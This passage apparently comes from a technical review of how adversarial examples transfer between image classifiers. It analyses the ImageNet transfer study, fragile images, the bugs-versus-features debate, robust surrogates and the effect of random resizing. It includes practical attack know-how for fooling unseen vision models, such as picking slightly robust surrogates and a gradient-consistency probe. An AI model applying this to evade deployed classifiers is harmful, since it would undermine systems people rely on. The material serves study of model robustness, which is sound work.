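The main weakness of all four experiments is that every perturbation came from the same attack, HopSkipJump. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the surrogate's label, so different runs on one image may produce nearly identical perturbations.

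Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. They proved that a version of their attack with access to gradients, which Katzir and Elovici's variant also has, converges to a point where the perturbation is exactly in line with the gradient. To first order, no small move along the boundary brings that point closer to the source image. An image can have several such points, but runs that converge to the same one give almost the same perturbation. The proof assumes two classes and a smooth boundary, so it does not strictly apply to the networks in these experiments.

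The original attack estimates the gradient from random samples, which adds some variation between runs. Katzir and Elovici calculated the gradient exactly, which removed that source of variation. They call the hundred examples independent but don't report the distances or angles between them. Each image in either dataset also has only nine wrong classes, so even if the perturbations were spread evenly, about eleven per image would lead to the same class.

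The 69–99% range on MNIST may therefore reflect how similar the perturbations are more than how much the image matters, and a different attack might transfer well from the same images.

The attack stops at the surrogate's boundary, which also helps explain the low transfer rates. The example transfers only if the target's boundary is at least as close to the source image in that direction. Because the attack chooses a direction in which the surrogate's boundary is unusually close, most other networks will have theirs further away. If the direction were chosen without reference to either network, and the two differed only in their starting values, the example would transfer about half the time. A larger perturbation in the same direction might transfer much more often, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they enlarged theirs.

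This makes the image averages harder to interpret. Because HopSkipJump has no fixed budget, it perturbs an image more when the surrogate's boundary is farther away. If the surrogate is unusually robust at one image, the attack needs a large perturbation, which will probably fool most of the other networks. That image then gets a high average, even if it is no easier to attack than other images. Some of the apparent image effect may therefore come from the combination of image and surrogate, or from the size of the perturbation. Katzir and Elovici don't report perturbation sizes, so we can't separate these explanations.

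### Tests with more varied perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried perturbations that were all perpendicular to one another, and so different by construction. Only about one in seven of these directions transferred between two convolutional MNIST networks. We can't tell from that average alone how much transfer depends on the source image.

In their search within the region where a fully connected surrogate is exactly linear, they found an average of 2.58 successful perpendicular perturbations per image, of which 0.45 transferred. For 70% of the images, none transferred. If each perturbation had the same 17% chance of transferring regardless of the image, none would transfer from 69% of images with two perturbations and 57% of images with three. The observed 70% is only slightly higher, and some images had only one perturbation or none, which raises the expected share. So when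 the perturbations of an image really differ, there is no clear sign here of an image effect as strong as the one Katzir and Elovici found, although two or three perturbations per image are too few to rule it out.

The later experiment closest to theirs is by Levy and colleagues, who took 100 images from each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, chest X-rays and road signs) and generated 27 PGD perturbations of each image. Each run had a random starting point, between 10 and 20 steps, and a step size between 0.1 and 0.3 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Unlike HopSkipJump, PGD does not deliberately stop at the boundary.

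These settings vary the strength of the attack as well as its direction. The weakest runs can move a pixel by at most one brightness step from its starting point, and the strongest by at most six. On ImageNet, the weakest runs therefore can't use the full budget of four steps. So differences between perturbations of one image could come from how far each run moved the pixels. Levy and colleagues wanted to find the best perturbation for an image the attacker cannot change, so they kept only the highest-ranked of the 27 and measured how often it fooled the target. That success rate can't be converted into a source share, which would require the results for all 27.

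## Differences between images in the ImageNet transfer study

Katzir and Elovici made a hundred perturbations of each image, but used at most 1,000 images at a time and tested them on near-identical targets. Ozbulak and colleagues applied only three attacks, but to 19,025 ImageNet photographs, and measured transfer between seven very different models.

### Seven models and 42 pairs

Five of the models are convolutional networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The other two, ViT-B and ViT-L, are the base and large versions of the vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. Ozbulak and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies from 56% for AlexNet to 82% for ViT-L. Each model is the surrogate for the other six, which gives 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs.

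The source images come from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. Ozbulak and colleagues kept the 38% that all seven models classify correctly. Such filtering was already common. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues chose 100 images that all five of their models labelled correctly, because if the target model already gets the original image wrong, its error on the adversarial version is weak evidence of transfer.

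The attacks were PGD, Carlini-Wagner and MI-FGSM. PGD and MI-FGSM ran for up to 50 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 38 on the 0-to-255 scale. For each image and attack, Ozbulak and colleagues counted the pairs in which the target gave a wrong label. This transfer count ranges from 0 to 42.

The study recorded 825,005 transferring examples, about a third of the 2.4 million possible. Nearly two thirds of them came from MI-FGSM. Each example is a success for one pair of models, so a single photograph can contribute up to 126.

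### What counts as a success

Researchers usually run an attack to the end and test the final image on the target. Ozbulak and colleagues tested the image on the other six models after every step and saved the successful versions with the smallest perturbation. Transfer to a model therefore counts as a success if any intermediate image fools it, even if the final one would not. A different version of the image may fool each of the six models. The transfer count is the number of models fooled at some point during the attack, which may be more than any single version fools. A black-box attacker could select images this way only by querying the target after every step.

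The formula for the count depends only on the target's label, so it might include an early version that fooled the target before it fooled the surrogate. Such a version would not meet the definition of transfer given earlier.

Ozbulak and colleagues aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class, but they counted any wrong label from the target model as a success. If an attack failed, they picked another class and tried again, for up to five attempts in all. The paper's supplement suggests that "failed" meant failing to transfer. If so, difficult images received more attempts than easy ones.

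Retries can change how much the image appears to matter. If each attempt transfers with probability 0.1 for one image and 0.5 for another, the image accounts for 19% of the variance in outcomes after a single attempt. Allowing up to five independent attempts raises the probabilities to 0.41 and 0.97, and the image's share to 36%. If the probabilities start at 0.5 and 0.9, allowing five attempts brings both close to 1, and the image's share falls from 19% to about 2%. So the retries may exaggerate the differences between images for model pairs where transfer is rare and hide them where it is common.

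### More variation than chance allows

The transfer count averaged 14.5 across the three attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues report that a large portion of the images had averages between 10 and 20, while 585 had averages below 5 and 1,743 had averages above 25.

These averages would vary somewhat even if all images were equally easy to attack. If outcomes were independent and their probabilities depended only on the attack and the pair of models, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, given the published transfer rates. Almost no image would average below 5 or above 25.

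But outcomes from a single attack run aren't independent, because the six targets receive versions of the same perturbed image. In the extreme case, every run fools either all six targets or none. The standard deviation could then reach 3.8, and roughly 170 of the 19,025 images would fall outside the range from 5 to 25. The actual number was 2,328, so the images differ by more than chance would produce.

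This is stronger evidence than the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments in one respect, because the differences between images hold across seven surrogates and three attacks, but it does not give a source share. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the successful versions with the smallest perturbations, so their results don't show how much different perturbations of one image vary under the same surrogate and attack.

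### Transfer count and perturbation size

For each image, Ozbulak and colleagues also recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled any target. Images with higher transfer counts tended to need less perturbation. The correlation was −0.67 for L2 size and −0.61 for L∞ size, and for individual attacks it ranged from −0.60 to −0.70. A correlation of −0.67 corresponds to about 45% of the variance, though the paper calls the relationship mild. The first-order condition predicts a negative correlation if some images have small margins on most models.

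Part of the correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined. The smallest perturbation is a minimum over all successful pairs, so an image with 30 successes has more chances to produce a small value than an image with three. Images with more successes would therefore tend to have a smaller minimum even if perturbation size did not depend on the image.

Looking at one target at a time reduces this problem, because each target has only six possible surrogates. Among PGD examples that fooled ViT-B, perturbations were smaller for images with a transfer count of at least 20 than for those with a count of at least 1, and smaller still for those with a count of at least 30. The other models showed a similar pattern. The relationship is therefore probably real, though weaker than the correlations suggest.

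### Images that ordinary noise can change

Ozbulak and colleagues then asked whether these images needed an attack at all. They altered each photograph in three ways that use no information about any model, always within the limit of 38 per pixel value:

- Uniform noise moved every pixel value up or down by 1 at random, step after step, in up to five runs.
- Gaussian noise added a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to every pixel value, in up to eleven separate draws.
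- The contrast change added one fixed amount to all pixel values, trying everything from −38 to 38. (This is really a change in brightness.)

At least one of these changes altered at least one model's prediction on 9,615 images, just over half of the total. Ozbulak and colleagues call these images fragile and the remaining 9,410 hard.

An image counts as fragile if just one of the seven models failed on it once in dozens of attempts, and the weaker models accounted for most of the failures. Ozbulak and colleagues report that Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's prediction on 7,027 images and AlexNet's on 3,785, but ViT-L's on only 544. A typical fragile image is therefore one that SqueezeNet or AlexNet barely classifies correctly.

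### Fragile images transfer more often

The difference between the two groups is large. The table gives the share of images whose PGD examples transferred for some of the 42 pairs.

| Surrogate → target | Fragile images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 75.2% | 23.9% |
| SqueezeNet → AlexNet | 42.2% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 50.9% | 14.8% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 46.5% | 15.1% |
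| ViT-L → AlexNet | 55.2% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16 → ViT-L | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 59.1% | 29.9% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 80.8% | 53.3% |

Averaged over all 42 pairs, PGD examples transferred 35.5% of the time from fragile images and 8.9% of the time from the others. The averages were 23.5% and 5.3% for Carlini-Wagner, and 76.0% and 57.9% for MI-FGSM. Fragile images had the higher rate in every one of the 126 combinations of attack and model pair. About 80% of the successful PGD transfers came from the fragile half of the images. (The PGD counts for the two groups add up to 3% more than the total in the same supplement, which is too small a discrepancy to affect the comparison.)

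Some of this is circular, because an image on which random noise changes SqueezeNet's prediction should also be easy to attack on SqueezeNet. But the fragile images were identified mainly by noise changing the predictions of the two weakest networks, and adversarial examples made from them also transferred more often to the strongest networks. AlexNet examples fooled ViT-L on 7.6% of the fragile images and 0.8% of the others. This suggests that an image close to one model's decision boundary tends to be close to other models' boundaries too.

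By a rough estimate from the PGD figures, whether an image is fragile explains about 10% of the variance in individual yes-or-no transfer outcomes, and the pair of models explains about 14%. The image's full contribution is probably larger than 10%, because images also differ within the fragile and non-fragile groups.

Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer to fragility. Fragility and transfer are better understood as two effects of a small margin, because both noise and a transferred perturbation can push an image with a small margin across the decision boundary. The experiment did not vary an image's fragility while holding everything else fixed, so it supports the descriptive claim about source images but leaves the causal claim open.

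### How often noise does as well as the attack

The noise test also affects how to interpret the transfer rates. If plain noise fools the target on an image, a transferred example made from that image is only weak evidence that the two models share an adversarial direction, because almost any change might have worked. Researchers often take transfer as a sign of such a direction, along which a step lowers both models' margins.

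Ozbulak and colleagues publish enough figures for a rough comparison. For each target, the table gives the number of images, out of 19,025, on which Gaussian noise changed the prediction. It then gives the same count for PGD examples from the least and most successful surrogates.

| Target | Gaussian noise | PGD, least successful surrogate | PGD, most successful surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3,785 | 4,191 (VGG-16) | 6,505 (ViT-L) |
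| SqueezeNet | 7,027 | 7,114 (ViT-B) | 9,101 (AlexNet) |
| VGG-16 | 2,149 | 3,755 (SqueezeNet) | 6,399 (DenseNet-121) |
| ResNet-50 | 1,187 | 1,893 (SqueezeNet) | 5,596 (DenseNet-121) |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,270 | 2,075 (SqueezeNet) | 5,286 (ResNet-50) |
| ViT-B | 640 | 569 (VGG-16) | 12,784 (ViT-L) |
| ViT-L | 544 | 454 (VGG-16) | 8,495 (ViT-B) |

Adversarial examples transferred from ViT-B to SqueezeNet 37% of the time, but noise fooled SqueezeNet just as often. Transfer from convolutional networks to transformers was also about as common as failures caused by noise. PGD examples made on SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 fooled ViT-B on between 569 and 799 images, compared with 640 for noise. Transfer between the two transformers, however, was many times more common than noise failures.

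The comparison between noise and PGD is not exact. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 has an L2 length of about 15 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, while the PGD examples that transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 had an average length of about 7. The larger size gives noise an advantage, but PGD had more attempts, since Ozbulak and colleagues tested up to 50 versions for each of up to five classes. A proper baseline would use noise of the same size, with the same number of attempts on the same image and target, and only successes beyond those of noise would count in the attack's favor. Szegedy and colleagues had already run a size-matched noise test on MNIST in 2013.

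The 9,410 images that aren't fragile partly solve this problem, because none of the noise tests changed any model's prediction on them. PGD examples made from these images still transferred from ViT-L to ViT-B 53% of the time and from AlexNet to SqueezeNet 24% of the time. Sensitivity to random noise probably doesn't explain these transfers, so they are better evidence of a shared direction. Only 18 of the 9,410 transferred from VGG-16 to ViT-L. Convolutional networks and transformers may still share such directions, since MI-FGSM examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled ViT-B on 20% of the same images.

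Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are orthogonal to each other, but a transferred perturbation can be almost perpendicular to the target model's gradient and still do far more damage than noise of the same length. The pictures in these experiments have 150,528 pixel values, so the cosine between a random direction and a given gradient is typically about 0.003. Two gradients at an angle of 87 degrees have a cosine of 0.05, almost twenty times as large.

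### The effect of keeping only easy images

Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images that all seven models classify correctly, so every wrong answer came from the change to the image. They describe the result as a best-case analysis. The filter also removes many of the images that would be easiest to attack. An image that AlexNet gets wrong is often difficult for other models too, and the models that get it right may do so by a small margin.

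ViT-B classifies about 80% of the validation set correctly and ViT-L about 82%, so both must be right on at least 62% of it, or about 31,000 images. The filter kept only 19,025. It therefore excluded at least about 12,000 images that were suitable for measuring transfer between the two transformers, because at least one of the other five models misclassified them.

If the missing images mostly had small margins, the remaining images have a narrower range of margins than ImageNet as a whole. As with the uniform test set described earlier, this would make the source look less important, and the differences that Ozbulak and colleagues found may be smaller than those in the full dataset. Filtering separately for each pair of models would keep more images and still exclude any that the surrogate or target already misclassifies, but the test set would then differ between pairs.

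### Where the transferred examples land

Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that many wrong labels were close to the right ones, such as one breed of dog for another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) followed this up with the original study's 289,244 PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples. It listed the five classes to which the target model gave its highest scores on the unaltered image. These are the correct class, which ranks first, and four wrong ones.

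The target's new label was one of those four in 71.1% of cases, and one of the top two wrong classes in 59.6%. A wrong class chosen at random from the 999 available would be one of the four only 0.4% of the time. The result was almost the same for PGD (71.5%) and Carlini-Wagner (70.5%). The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the examples, but the abstract and the tables both give 71%.

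Each attack aimed for a random wrong class rather than these classes, and the target models rarely predicted that class. Ozbulak and colleagues found that, with PGD, ViT-B predicted the intended class for 7.7% of images when ViT-L was the surrogate, and ViT-L did so for 3.7% when ViT-B was the surrogate. No other pair exceeded 1.2%. So even when the perturbation determines whether the target model makes a mistake, the image and the target model largely determine which wrong class it predicts.

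This fits the idea that many source images are close to a boundary. If the correct class loses its lead, the model predicts the runner-up, whatever class the attacker targeted. The study's design probably strengthens the pattern, though, because the researchers saved the successful versions with the smallest perturbations, and these tended to have only just crossed the nearest boundary. They do not report which classes the models predict when noise causes the error. If those classes are also mostly among the top five, the 71% is weak evidence about adversarial attacks in particular.

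Ozbulak and colleagues also sorted the results by type of object, using ImageNet's class hierarchy. Dividing their counts by the number of source images gives the average number of successful transfers per image, out of a possible 84 (42 pairs with two attacks each).

| Source images | Classes in group | Successful transfers per image | Labelled as another class in the group | Expected if wrong labels were random | Labelled as one of the top five |
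|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 21.3 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 11.6 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Felines | 13 | 12.2 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 10.6 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Clothing | 49 | 17.9 | 38.8% | 4.8% | 70.8% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 12.8 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Beverages | 4 | 30.7 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 74.3% |
| All images | 1,000 | 15.2 | – | – | 71.1% |

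An image's subject therefore affects how often it transfers. Pictures of dogs transferred almost twice as often as pictures of birds. (The figure for beverages comes from only 40 images.)

The size of this effect depends on what counts as an error. If only labels outside the group count, the average falls to 3.3 for both dogs and birds, and the difference between them disappears. ImageNet has well over a hundred classes of dog, many of which look alike, so a small change to an image can easily switch the predicted label from one breed to another. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such a mistake should count as a successful attack when the security concern is something like a car misreading a road sign. For beverages, most errors fall outside the group, so the same rule would leave their average at about 26.5.

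### Newer models

The study's newest models date from 2020. No one seems to have repeated the study on classifiers from 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear whether vision-language models would show the same differences between images.

Recent work on a related task, distinguishing real from manipulated media, suggests that transferability may not be a fixed property of an input. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested two attacks, which fooled a target 7% and 20% of the time when averaged over all surrogates. The median success rates rose to 97% and 96% for an idealized attacker who could use every surrogate except the target itself. The paper concludes that examples from different surrogates fool complementary subsets of the inputs.

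Switching surrogates could not have raised success that far if some inputs resisted transfer whatever the attacker did. Inputs may still differ in how many surrogates work for them, which is closer to what the ImageNet transfer count measures. Some of the increase may also come from surrogates that closely resemble the target, since for the attack with the lower average, transfer depended most on whether the surrogate and target had exactly the same backbone (the main network inside a detector).

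## Same images, different perturbations

Ozbulak and colleagues ran three attacks on the same 19,025 photographs and the same 42 pairs of models, which gives 799,050 possible transfers per attack. PGD achieved 173,542 of them (21.7%), Carlini-Wagner 115,688 (14.5%) and MI-FGSM 535,775 (67.1%). The images can't explain these differences, because they were the same each time. PGD and MI-FGSM must have had different outcomes in at least 45% of attempts, because their success rates differ by that much.

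By a rough calculation from these totals, the choice among the three attacks explains about 24% of the variance in yes-or-no outcomes, and whether the image is fragile explains about 5%. The fragility figure again understates the image's contribution, and a different set of attacks would give different figures.

### How much of the difference is size

PGD and MI-FGSM limit the change to each pixel value, while Carlini-Wagner tries to keep the perturbation's L2 length small. Among examples that transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the average L2 length of the perturbation was 3.2 for Carlini-Wagner, 7.0 for PGD and 22.2 for MI-FGSM.

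The largest change to any pixel value was almost the same for all three, at 0.07 or 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. Changing all 150,528 values in a picture by 0.07 would give an L2 length of about 27. MI-FGSM therefore changed most values by nearly the maximum, while PGD changed most of them much less. This is probably because momentum keeps MI-FGSM's successive steps in the same direction, while PGD's steps partly cancel.

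Perturbation length also seems to matter when the ranking of the attacks changes. Ozbulak and colleagues give average lengths for seven pairs of models. In six, Carlini-Wagner's perturbations were less than half as long as PGD's and transferred less often. In the seventh, from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, they were slightly longer than PGD's and their largest pixel change was about twice as big. They transferred 68% of the time, compared with 48% for PGD.

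Size is a property of the perturbation, so this is still evidence that the perturbation matters. But it doesn't show whether two perturbations of the same size, made from the same image, can differ in whether they transfer.

### Features and bugs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a theory that predicts such differences. In their theory, many perturbations work by adding or removing non-robust features. Suppose networks learn to recognise cats partly from a faint texture that people don't notice. A perturbation that adds this texture to a picture of a dog should then fool any network that learned it.

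To test the theory, they trained new networks on adversarial examples alone. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog until an existing network called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". Nearly every label in the resulting training set looks wrong to a person. The new networks still classified unaltered test images well above chance, which they could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the existing network.

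Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10% and normal training reached 94.1%. With randomly chosen wrong labels, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly. In a stricter version, they gave every image the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned from the visible content would then predict the next class for every test image and score close to zero. The trained network scored 33.4%, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

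Nakkiran replied in the same year that adversarial examples can also be bugs. As Crawford and colleagues describe his method, the perturbation must make the attacked network give the wrong label while a group of identically trained networks keeps giving the correct one. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such examples, accuracy on ordinary images was about chance, at 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones. These perturbations fool a network without containing anything that another network can learn.

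### A test under random shifts and rotations

Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug. They reasoned that bugs should be easy to disturb. Training uses randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured versions of each picture, which encourages the network to rely on features that survive these changes. An adversarial example that uses those features should also survive the changes.

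The researchers made two sets of adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 test images, both with a budget of 16/255 (16 brightness steps per pixel value). They used ordinary PGD for one set and Nakkiran's method for the other, then applied the random changes used in training.

| Examples | Wrong label before the changes | Wrong label after | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
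| Built not to transfer | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Both attacks fooled the attacked network on nearly every image, but the results after the random changes were almost opposite. Part of the difference may come from the second goal in Nakkiran's method. That goal could leave an example only just across the attacked network's decision boundary, where any disturbance would push it back.

These examples count against the causal claim that replacing the perturbation would hardly change whether an example transfers. On about 98% of the images, Nakkiran's perturbations fit the budget and fool the surrogate, so they are fair replacements there. The claim can therefore hold only for a narrower set of alternatives, such as the perturbations an attacker who wants transfer would produce. The evidence would be stronger if Crawford and colleagues had also reported how often the examples fool networks not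 used to make them.

### Measuring how much other networks notice

Most adversarial examples come from attacks with no such second goal, so Crawford and colleagues needed a way to tell which of them are bugs. Their measure, JSΔ, compares how a group of similar networks responds to the source image x and to the adversarial example x′:

JSΔ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ(y, y′)

Here f̃ is the group's average output, a list of class probabilities. JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows the more they differ. The denominator ρ(y, y′) is the average distance between the group's outputs for two ordinary images, one from the correct class y and one from the wrong class y′. Dividing by it corrects for how confident the networks are in general.

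If the group's outputs for ordinary images of a dog and a cat are typically 0.8 apart, and the perturbation moves its output for a dog by 0.04, JSΔ is 0.05. The perturbation barely changes the other networks' output, so the example is probably a bug. A value of 1 would mean that the perturbation changes the output as much as replacing the dog with a real cat typically does.

The measure assumes that networks trained with different random seeds have similar decision boundaries because they learn the same features. If so, a perturbation that changes the whole group's outputs must have altered a feature, while one that changes only the attacked network's output must have exploited a quirk of that network. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier work to support this assumption, but accept that it will fail where results vary a lot between training runs. Katzir and Elovici expected random starting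 values to matter much more, but the agreement among their own CIFAR-10 networks fits the assumption better.

Even if the assumption holds, a low JSΔ measures poor transfer to near-identical networks, and calling this a "bug" is an interpretation. A high JSΔ does not guarantee transfer to a different architecture, because all ResNet-50s might share a feature that vision transformers ignore.

### From bugs to features as the budget grows

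Crawford and colleagues applied the measure to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design but different seeds to serve as the group. They attacked the test images with 100 steps of PGD at several budgets and counted only the examples that changed the attacked network's label. The table shows how many of these had a JSΔ below 0.10 and the attacked network's accuracy under attack.

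| Budget | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: JSΔ below 0.10 | SVHN: accuracy | SVHN: JSΔ below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 47.7% | 34.7% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 17.5% | 21.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 0.7% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 3/255 to 8/255 cut the share of successful examples with a low JSΔ, meaning that they barely affected the other networks, from 39.6% to 0.2%. The attack fooled the network it targeted on nearly all the images at both budgets. So for more than a third of the test images, a larger budget was enough to turn an example that barely affected the other networks into one that clearly did. The lowest budget is hard to compare with these two, because the attack succeeded on only about a third of the images, presumably the easiest.

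Crawford and colleagues conclude that the attack switches from bugs to features once the budget is large enough. A simpler possible explanation is that the perturbation only gets larger. By the first-order condition, a longer step in the same direction moves every network's scores further, so JSΔ would rise even if the kind of perturbation didn't change. Scaling the 3/255 perturbations up to 8/255 without recomputing them, much as Szegedy and colleagues did with theirs on MNIST, would help separate the two explanations.

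The training method also affects how many examples have a low JSΔ. With sharpness-aware minimization, which favors networks whose loss stays low when their parameters change slightly, the share at 3/255 fell from 39.6% to 16.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.7% to 0.2% on SVHN. The four comparison networks were trained the same way, so the improvement may come from them as much as from the attacked network.

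On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 trained to resist attack, bugs remained common at larger budgets, making up 36.6% of successful examples at 8/255 before falling to 3.5% at 32/255. Another ResNet-50 gave almost no bugs at 8/255, so the effect of a given budget on transfer depends on the network.

### One perturbation for many images

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) measured how well universal perturbations transfer. They computed one pattern for each of six ImageNet networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and added each pattern to validation images they had not used to compute it.

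The pattern computed on VGG-19 changed that network's label on 77.8% of the images and the other five networks' labels on 53.6% to 73.5%. Across all 30 pairs of different networks, the rates ranged from about 39% to 74%. An attacker can therefore get a good deal of transfer without knowing anything about the particular image.

However, the same result shows that a perturbation not tailored to the image can still succeed or fail depending on the image. At a rate of 53.6%, the pattern failed on nearly half of the images. The perturbation, the surrogate and the target were all fixed, so only the image can explain why the pattern worked on some images and not others. The source share for a single universal perturbation would be 100% by definition, because there are no other perturbations of the same image to compare.

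### Changing the surrogate on the same images

The surrogate can affect transfer only through the perturbation. If changing the surrogate has a large effect on transfer for a fixed set of images, that is therefore also evidence that the perturbation matters.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, picked one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and assigned each image a wrong class at random. They used several versions of ResNet-50 to craft perturbations of these images, with a budget of 16/255. Some versions had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly. The strength of this training is the L2 length of the perturbations it uses. The table shows how often the target model predicted the assigned class. Cross-entropy is the usual loss function, and the logit loss pushes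 up the score of the assigned class.

| Surrogate and loss function | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 9.6% | 40.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, logit loss | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Strength 0.1, logit loss | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Strength 1, logit loss | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

With the logit loss, a little adversarial training of the surrogate raised the success rate on ViT from 3.9% to 33.4%, so the outcome changed for at least 295 of the 1,000 images. The success rate on CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions, rose from almost zero to 11.2%. On VGG-16, changing only the loss function quadrupled the success rate, and also changing the surrogate nearly doubled the new rate.

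Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every network they tested, whereas ordinary networks share fewer features with each other. With too much adversarial training, a network stops using some non-robust features that the targets still use. An adversarial training strength of 0.1 worked best for attacking convolutional networks, while stronger training worked better for attacking CLIP.

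Other results seem to contradict this. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks across 181 models. On average, attacks did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 49.2 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate on CIFAR-10 and by 25.1 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate had an advantage, but it was only 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

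The two results are probably compatible. Fenaux and colleagues took their surrogates from a public collection of models built to withstand attack, so the surrogates were likely well past the point where more robustness stops helping. Their ImageNet budget was also only 4/255. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, attacked undefended ImageNet models at 4/255 and 16/255, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one as surrogates. At 16/255, the robust surrogate succeeded 76.0% of the time and the ordinary one 44.0%, but at 4/255 the rates were 34.9% and 32.5%. These rates include images that the target already misclassified. So the best surrogate for a given set of images depends on the budget as well as the target.

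### Random resizing and the Scissors Effect

Jiang and Chen studied input diversity, a common addition to transfer attacks. At each step, the attack may randomly resize the image and pad it back to its original size before computing the gradient. This is meant to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate, since it has to work on many versions of the image. Most later attacks use input diversity by default.

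The experiment used MI-FGSM to attack 1,000 ImageNet images and tested the resulting adversarial examples on four models with different architectures. With the ordinary surrogate, random resizing raised the success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With the robust one, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. The effect is named after scissors because the two success rates move in opposite directions as the probability of resizing increases.

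To see how much robustness it takes to reverse the effect, they used versions of one ResNet-50 that differed only in their adversarial training budget. They attacked Swin-B, a vision transformer, on 500 images.

| Training budget | Success without resizing | Success with resizing | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
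| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Even the smallest amount of adversarial training made resizing harmful. Against a second target, resizing was clearly harmful only at 2/255 and above. The results without resizing also confirm that slight robustness helps, this time for untargeted attacks. Replacing the ordinary surrogate with the 0.5/255 version changed the outcome for at least 47% of the images.

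The effect is weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, resizing half of the time raised success by 2 to 4 points on ordinary surrogates and lowered it by about 4 points on robust ones. The effect nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The reversal holds for other attacks. Jiang and Chen tried ten attacks, and resizing made all of them less successful on the robust surrogate and nine of them more successful on the ordinary one. The ten attacks are so similar that Jiang and Chen count them as only four or five independent tests.

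The proposed explanation is that an ordinary network's gradient is noisy. Random resizing pushes the gradient off course, but averaging over many resized versions removes noise, which helps more than the change in direction hurts. A robust network's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing mainly pushes it off course. Measurements on 15 surrogates mostly support this. Averaging reduced the variance of the gradient on all six ordinary networks and increased it on eight of the nine robust ones, while the shift in direction was similar in both groups. The exception was the robust network trained at 8/255. Its measurements resembled those of an ordinary network, but resizing still reduced its success by 6.6 points, so the explanation is incomplete.

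### A probe for gradient consistency

An attacker can check how noisy a surrogate's gradient is before attacking. Jiang and Chen's probe adds a little random noise ξ to the image, up to 1/255 per pixel value, and measures how much the gradient turns:

LGC(x) = (1/K) Σ cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + ξ_k))

The probe compares one model's gradients at neighbouring points, using K = 5 noisy copies of the image, whereas gradient alignment compares two models at one image. A value near 1 means that the gradient hardly changes. On ImageNet, ordinary surrogates averaged between 0.36 and 0.90, and robust ones averaged 0.98 or more, except for the network trained at 8/255, which averaged 0.80. The rule is to turn resizing off if the average is above 0.92.

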